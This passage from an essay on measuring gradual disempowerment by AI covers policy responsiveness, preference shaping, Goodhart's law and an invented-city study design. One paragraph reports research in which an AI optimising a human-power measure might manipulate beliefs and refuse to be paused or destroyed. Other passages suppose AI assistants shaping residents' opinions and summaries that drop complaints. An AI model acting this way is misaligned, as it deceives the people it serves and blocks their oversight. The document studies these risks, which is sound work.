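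Estimates of responsiveness are also too imprecise to give early warning. The estimate for average citizens had a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.08 with 22 years of data and about 81 issues a year. With a single year's data, the standard error would be about 0.38. The coefficient would then have to change by about 1 from one year to the next before we could be reasonably sure that the change was real, and none of the coefficients in the study was that large. A researcher could pool ten years of data, but would then detect a loss of influence only long after it began.

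### If people come to want what they get

The most serious weakness of using responsiveness to measure gradual disempowerment is that it can look perfect when institutions shape what people want. Suppose the council with the AI planning system makes 20 decisions, and most residents agree with 12 of them. The council then has an assistant explain the other eight to anyone who asks, and most residents come to agree with six of those. Policy now matches majority opinion on 18 of the 20 decisions, so measured responsiveness has risen from 60 to 90 per cent, although the council hasn't changed any of its decisions.

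Nobody needs to persuade the residents for this to happen. Like Elster's fox, people may stop wanting things that the council never provides.

Recording opinion before each decision, as Gilens and Page did, rules out only cases in which people accept a decision after it is made. If the council already knows what it will do next year, the assistant can start preparing residents now, and a survey taken shortly before the vote will show that they agree.

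Gilens and Page recognised that elites may shape public opinion, and thought this might help explain why affluent and average citizens agree so often. They argued that this shaping of opinion can't have greatly inflated their estimate of average citizens' influence, since the estimate was close to zero. The same argument can't be made for a high estimate, which could mean either that the government follows the public or that the public follows the government.

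Shaped preferences also make the regression less precise, which would weaken the method in the societies where researchers most need it. The standard error of each group's coefficient is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between the two groups' preferences. If AI assistants brought average citizens' opinions closer to those of the affluent, raising the correlation from 0.78 to 0.95, the standard error would double. At a correlation of 0.99, it would be more than four times its value at 0.78.

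Surveys also miss non-issues. Gilens and Page's data include many proposals that Congress never seriously discussed, so they capture some agenda control. But the data include only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. Before anyone in Gary raised the issue of smoke, a survey on current political issues would probably not have included it.

### Comparing policy with earlier preferences

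One way round the problem is to compare decisions with what people wanted before the influence began. If the council had surveyed residents before it introduced the assistant, a researcher would find that policy matched current opinion in 90 per cent of cases and earlier opinion in 60 per cent. The 30-point gap would show that the improvement came from changes in what residents wanted rather than in what the council did.

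The gap alone doesn't show that the assistant manipulated anyone, because residents may have changed their minds after learning something true. Researchers should survey the same people each time, because otherwise newcomers who came for jobs at the factory could make it look as if opinions had changed.

New issues are harder because the first survey couldn't have asked about a proposal that didn't exist yet. It could instead ask about general trade-offs, such as how much extra tax residents would pay to prevent ten hospital admissions a year. Researchers could later work out what those answers imply for a new proposal, though they would have to make assumptions that residents might reject.

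Old preferences also become less relevant. A council that followed a 20-year-old survey exactly would score 100 per cent for matching earlier opinion, but might be ignoring everyone who lives in the town now. Researchers should therefore publish the match with earlier opinion next to the match with current opinion, without treating either as the correct one.

### Using changes in opinion that AI did not cause

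A second approach is to find something other than AI that changes what people want, and see whether policy changes too. The test needs an event that affects policy only through what people want. An explosion at a similar plant abroad, for example, might turn residents against the factory, but officials would hear about it too, and might tighten the rules even if they didn't care what residents thought.

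Researchers could create one. They might choose half of a city's districts at random and send residents there accurate figures on asthma, without telling the city council which districts received them. Responsiveness is then:

difference in policy between the two sets of districts ÷ difference in opinion between them

For example, if support for stricter smoke inspections rises to 55 per cent in the districts that received the figures and stays at 40 per cent in the others, opinion differs by 15 points. If the council then approves stricter inspections at 26 per cent of sites in the first set and 20 per cent in the second, policy differs by six points. Responsiveness is 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. If responsiveness were 0.4 before the council adopted AI and 0.05 afterwards, residents would probably have lost influence, provided there were enough districts to rule out chance.

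The researchers couldn't stop a resident from forwarding the figures to the council, but they could ask officials afterwards what they had seen and exclude any district where the figures had reached officials directly.

If the assistant argued residents out of their new concern, opinion would hardly differ between the districts, and dividing by that near-zero difference would give a meaningless result. But the researchers would still learn that accurate information no longer changed residents' minds. To test whether the assistant was responsible, they could randomly assign some residents to go without it for a month and see whether the figures had a larger effect on them.

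Close elections offer a third test that doesn't rely on surveys. Researchers could compare towns where a candidate who promised to end night shifts won by less than two percentage points with towns where a similar candidate lost by less than two. Luck often decides such close contests, so the towns should be alike in most other ways. If night shifts end no more often in the towns where the candidate won, the vote made little difference. This test won't work if people's wants have been shaped so that night shifts are no longer a campaign issue, because no candidate will then promise to end them.

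### What happens when an indicator becomes a target?

Indicators become less reliable once people gain something by improving them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A government that wanted to protect human influence might give tax relief to companies with a high labour share, or require that people make a certain proportion of important decisions. Companies could then raise their labour share by paying their owners salaries instead of dividends, and meet the decision requirement by hiring staff to click "approve". A parliament could make its legislation look simpler by moving the difficult parts into technical annexes or software.

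Rewarding responsiveness would be riskier, because the easiest way to improve the figure may be to change what people want. Suppose the council's chief executive received a bonus if policy matched opinion in 80 per cent of cases instead of the current 60. She could reach the target by changing four decisions, which might mean paying for smoke filters or upsetting the factory. She could also have the assistant explain the council's reasons more persuasively in the weeks before the survey, which would cost almost nothing. The bonus would then encourage the preference shaping that the indicator already fails to detect.

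Less drastic tricks would also work. The council could ask residents only about issues where it already agreed with them, or do what they wanted on library opening hours and ignore them on the factory. Weighting each decision by how much it matters to residents would help, as long as the council did not choose the weights.

AI systems could exploit a target too. Heitzig and Potham considered what an AI system might do if its objective were to increase a measure of human power. Such a system would have many desirable incentives, but it might also manipulate people's beliefs, because the measure depends partly on them. It might sometimes refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it, because it can't raise its score while paused, and it could widen the gap in power between itself and individual people. The analysis did not cover people's ability to influence one another's power, which is a large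 part of politics.

An independent body could make the council's indicator harder to manipulate by writing the survey questions, keeping them secret until the day of the survey and drawing some from residents' complaints. It could also hold the earlier record of preferences, which nobody can change later. If a poor result led to an investigation of particular decisions instead of the loss of a bonus, officials would have less reason to improve the number without improving what it measures.

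## How could the methods be combined in one study?

Almost every measure described so far can give the same reading whether people have lost influence or gladly delegated it. Combining measures that go wrong for different reasons helps, because an innocent explanation then has to fit several results. The following example uses an invented city, and all its figures are invented too.

The city uses an AI system to sort residents' complaints, summarise them for 40 district committees and recommend actions to staff. The committees set priorities for local spending. Two years after the system arrived, researchers collect four figures:

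| Figure | Innocent reading | Reading as a loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff change 2% of recommendations | The system is nearly always right | Staff approve recommendations without reading them |
| Staff catch 18 of 60 seeded errors | The planted errors were harder to spot than real ones | Staff have stopped checking |
| Damp housing makes up 9% of complaints but 1% of summary items | The summary combines hundreds of letters about the same few buildings | The system drops the complaints or files them under something else |
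| Residents' satisfaction rises from 62% to 71% | The city makes repairs faster | Residents like the prompt, polite replies and have stopped expecting repairs |

The innocent reading of the 2 per cent is quite possible, as a real trial in Switzerland shows. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss migration authority decided where about 2,000 refugee cases, each an individual or a family, should live. Half received a recommendation from an algorithm that tried to maximise employment, and half received a random one under equivalent regional quotas. Officials had the final say and didn't know which kind they were seeing, but they rarely departed from the algorithm's choice. Three years later, 47.7 per cent of the cases with random recommendations had an adult in work, and the rate was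 5.2 percentage points higher for cases with the algorithm's recommendations. People can therefore benefit from advice that officials seldom reject, though the employment results don't show how much say the refugees had in where they lived.

In the invented city, the planted errors make the innocent explanation harder to accept. Suppose every change staff make corrects a real error, and they catch real errors as often as planted ones, 30 per cent of the time. If they change 2 per cent of cases, the system must be wrong in about 6.7 per cent (2 ÷ 0.30), and staff let 4.7 per cent through. This estimate is rough because with only 60 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 20 to 43 per cent, and some of the changes may have been matters of taste.

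The two percentages for damp measure different things, since one is a share of complaint letters and the other a share of summary items. Suppose 900 of 10,000 letters are about damp, and one of the summary's 100 items covers it. Damp would make up 1 per cent of the summary whether that item was "900 tenants report damp, mostly in four blocks" or "a tenant reports mould". Only the first would be a good summary, so the researchers have to read the item.

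They should also break down the satisfaction figure. If the survey covers people who complained, satisfaction among those with damp homes could fall from 62 to 20 per cent while the overall figure rose to 71, as long as satisfaction among everyone else reached 76 per cent.

### Showing committees the raw complaints

To test whether the summaries keep damp off the agenda, the researchers choose 20 of the 40 committees at random and send them a random sample of raw complaints along with the usual summary. Over the next six months, damp reaches the agenda in 6 of these 20 committees and in 1 of the other 20. The difference is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, which is Dahl's measure of power applied to the raw complaints.

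Chance could have produced this difference. If the letters had no effect, the same seven committees would have discussed damp anyway, and the random draw would have put at least six of them in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. This is the two-sided *p* of 0.09 from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The true effect could be anything from roughly zero to nearly 50 percentage points.

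Of the 20 committees that received the letters, 14 did not take up damp, so even if 0.25 is correct, something besides the summary must have stopped them. They may have had more urgent business, or believed they had no power over landlords.

The closest precedent is a 2008 trial in New Mexico. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This suggests that representatives sometimes don't follow their constituents' opinions because they don't know what they are. But the proposals were already on the agenda, so the trial didn't test whether information can put an issue there.

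Legislators may also have passed the results on to colleagues. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the data, found signs of such sharing and concluded that the total effect was twice as large as reported. After a 2016 correction fixed a coding error, the evidence was too weak to show that second-hand information had changed any votes. Sharing in the city could also make the two groups of committees more alike and hide a real effect. One committee raised damp without receiving the letters, so the researchers should ask it how it heard about the problem.

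### What a larger trial would need

With 20 committees in each group, the trial had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. For an 80 per cent chance, it would need about 85 committees in total, or about 230 if the true effect is half as large. Planning for the smaller effect would be safer, because small trials with striking results tend to overstate the true effect.

The city has only 40 committees. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in 2025, suggests that an office with few staff can randomise individual cases, or the days on which each person uses the AI. That would work less well here, because committee members who read about damp in March will still remember it in April. The researchers could instead recruit other cities that use the same system.

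The researchers could also follow ten issues instead of one, choosing them from the raw complaints before anyone compares the complaints with the summaries. If they picked damp because it had the biggest gap between the two, that gap may be partly due to chance. Ten issues would not give ten times as much information, because a committee that takes up one neglected problem is probably more likely to take up another.

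### What would clerks have done?

So far the study has no human baseline. The *Guidance* advises departments to document exactly how they work before they introduce AI. If the city didn't do this, the researchers can ask experienced clerks to summarise one month's complaints without seeing the AI's version. If damp makes up 2 per cent of the clerks' items, most of the drop from 9 per cent would have happened without AI. If it makes up 7 per cent, the AI system is the more likely cause of the drop. Clerks who volunteer for a study may be more careful than usual, so the researchers should compare their work with any surviving summaries from before the system was introduced.

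Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. For the summaries, this would mean adding a version in which clerks edit the AI's draft, and that version might be the best. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial at an American child protection agency, where teams decided which of 4,681 reported families to investigate. The teams could consult an algorithm's risk score for a random set of families, and children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams didn't simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it drew their attention to facts the algorithm had not used, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

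Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which neither the agency nor the algorithm had produced. The city could similarly send independent inspectors to a random sample of homes to find out how common damp is.

Counting appeals would be easier but less reliable. The *Guidance* imagines officers who reject 10 per cent of grant applications when AI helps them look for fraud, and 5 per cent when it doesn't. Applicants in the two groups appeal and win equally often, which the *Guidance* takes as a sign that the extra rejections were correct. But people won't appeal if they have given up complaining or never hear about the decision.

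### Would residents accept the omission?

Suppose the clerks' summaries do mention damp far more often. Residents might still prefer the AI's version, for example because the city already sends damp complaints straight to housing inspectors. To find out, the researchers show a random sample of residents what the AI's summary left out and the city's reason, and ask whether they endorse the omission.

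Researchers should report the answers of people with damp homes separately. If 75 per cent of all residents endorse the omission but only 20 per cent of those with damp homes do, the majority may simply not mind hearing less about a problem they don't have.

People can agree or disagree with a survey statement without having to act on it, so the researchers should also observe what residents do. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel did this in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), a study of 236 villages in Sierra Leone. A programme called GoBifo had given randomly chosen villages grants and required them to involve women and young adults in decisions. Afterwards, Casey and her colleagues offered every village vouchers for building materials, which were valid only if the villagers raised twice the vouchers' value themselves. The offer let them observe whether villagers could act together, rather than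 rely on survey answers.

In the city, residents who object to damp being left out of the summaries could petition to change the rule that sorts complaints. If the city changes the rule and damp starts to appear in the summaries, the system made a mistake and residents corrected it. If thousands sign and nothing changes for a year without a good reason, such as a legal obstacle, residents have lost influence over how the city handles their complaints.

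### Could the city manage without the system?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency partly as the practical ability to change the arrangements that govern AI. If the city can't cope without the system, it has less of this ability, because the supplier can refuse almost any request.

The researchers could switch the system off in four randomly chosen districts for two weeks and measure how many complaints staff handle, how large the backlog grows and whether the committees still receive usable summaries. Urgent complaints, such as reports of gas leaks, would need a separate route so that the test doesn't delay them.

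Slower work during a drill would not show that the city is trapped, since most offices would also slow down without email. It matters more whether the city could restore an acceptable service by rehiring clerks or changing supplier, soon enough and at a cost it could afford. A drill can't test this directly, but it can reveal problems such as complaints stored in a format that only the supplier's software can read.

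### Saying in advance what would count against disempowerment

A study with this many measures is likely to find something alarming by chance. If researchers test 20 independent indicators and nothing is wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will give *p* below 0.05.

Casey and colleagues dealt with this problem in Sierra Leone by writing a pre-analysis plan, a dated list of hypotheses, measures and calculations completed before anyone analyses the results. They found that the GoBifo programme had improved local infrastructure and the village economy but had no lasting effect on who took part in decisions. They also showed that, without a plan, they could have selected results to support either of two opposite, wrong conclusions about village institutions. Miguel, in *A pre-analysis plan example*, notes that a World Bank study without a registered plan found much more positive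 effects from the same programme. He says it is hard to tell whether selective reporting was involved. The World Bank study was also qualitative, which could explain some of the difference.

For the city, the plan might include this table:

| Test | Counts against disempowerment | Counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' summaries | Clerks mention damp about as rarely as the AI does | Clerks mention it at least three times as often |
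| Raw complaints | A large trial rules out an effect of 10 points or more | A large trial finds an effect of at least 10 points |
| Residents shown the omission | Most people with damp homes endorse it | Most of them reject it |
| Petition to change the rule | The city changes it within six months | A year later it has neither changed the rule nor given a good reason |
| Two weeks without the system | Staff keep an acceptable service going, or the city has a realistic plan to restore one | Neither |

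The thresholds are arbitrary, but the researchers can't move them after seeing the results. They should also say which rows matter most. The last two show whether people can still change what the city does, so good results there should outweigh bad ones elsewhere. If the city changes the rule when residents object and can manage without the system, the researchers should count the study as evidence against disempowerment, even if staff miss most of the planted errors. The missed errors would still show that the city needs better checking.

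A null result from the original trial of 40 committees would be weak evidence for or against an effect, because the trial was more likely than not to miss an effect of 0.25.

A plan can also leave out something important. Casey and colleagues recommend letting researchers depart from the plan if they record each change and publish the data. If tenants mention during interviews that the complaint form has no category for damp, the researchers should follow this up and label the finding as unplanned.

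### Separate figures or one index?

A city council might prefer a single score. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out ten steps for building one, from a theory of what the score should measure to its presentation. One step is choosing how much each indicator counts. The handbook calls these weights "essentially value judgements", even when a statistical method supplies them.

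Before researchers can weight the override rate in an index, they need to know whether a higher rate is better or worse, and nobody can say which it is.

Suppose the city leaves it out and averages the other three figures on a scale from 0 to 100. Error detection scores 30, satisfaction scores 71, and damp scores 11 because its share of the summary is a ninth of its share of the complaints. The average is 37. The next year, satisfaction rises to 90 and damp's share of the summary halves, which lowers its score to 5.6. The average rises to 42, although the committees hear even less about damp.

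Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root penalises low scores more heavily, and the index then falls from 29 to 25. But this method still lets a gain in one score make up for a loss in another. If satisfaction had stayed at 71 and staff had caught twice as many errors, the better checking would have exactly cancelled the halving of the damp score. The handbook describes methods that don't allow such trade-offs, but in their basic form they record only which of two places did better on each indicator, not how large the difference was.

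In Sierra Leone, a single average of all the outcomes might have made the programme look successful, even though it had not changed who took part in decisions. Innovations for Poverty Action's *GoBifo Project Evaluation Report* instead gives one average for each group of related outcomes, including 0.69 standard deviations for how well villages carried out the project and 0.27 for local infrastructure. Reporting group averages side by side is a reasonable compromise when there are too many indicators to list.

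Separate figures also help the city work out which problem to fix, which it can't tell from an index of 37. Staff who miss errors may need fewer files, but if the summary leaves out damp, the sorting rule needs to change.

The case for an index is mainly political. According to the OECD, a single figure is easier for the public to understand and attracts media attention, which can help hold governments to account. The United Nations has faced the same choice in looking for measures of progress to use alongside GDP. Its High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) proposed a dashboard, partly because growth in economic or human capital can mask damage to nature. But people the group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. Bizikova and Adhikari report that the group could not agree on a headline figure. By September, the United Nations (2026) still described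 opinion as divided between no headline number, a few, and a single index.

Separate figures also make it easy to quote only the flattering one. The mayor of the invented city would probably announce that satisfaction had reached 71 per cent without mentioning damp. A single index that included damp would at least prevent that.

The city could get some of this benefit without an index by publishing all its figures in one table, with an alert if any of them crosses a threshold set in advance. A high score on one measure could not then hide a low score on another. But there would be more false alarms. If nothing was wrong and each of five independent measures had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the city would still see at least one alert 23 per cent of the time, so researchers should repeat the measurement before anyone acts on an alert.
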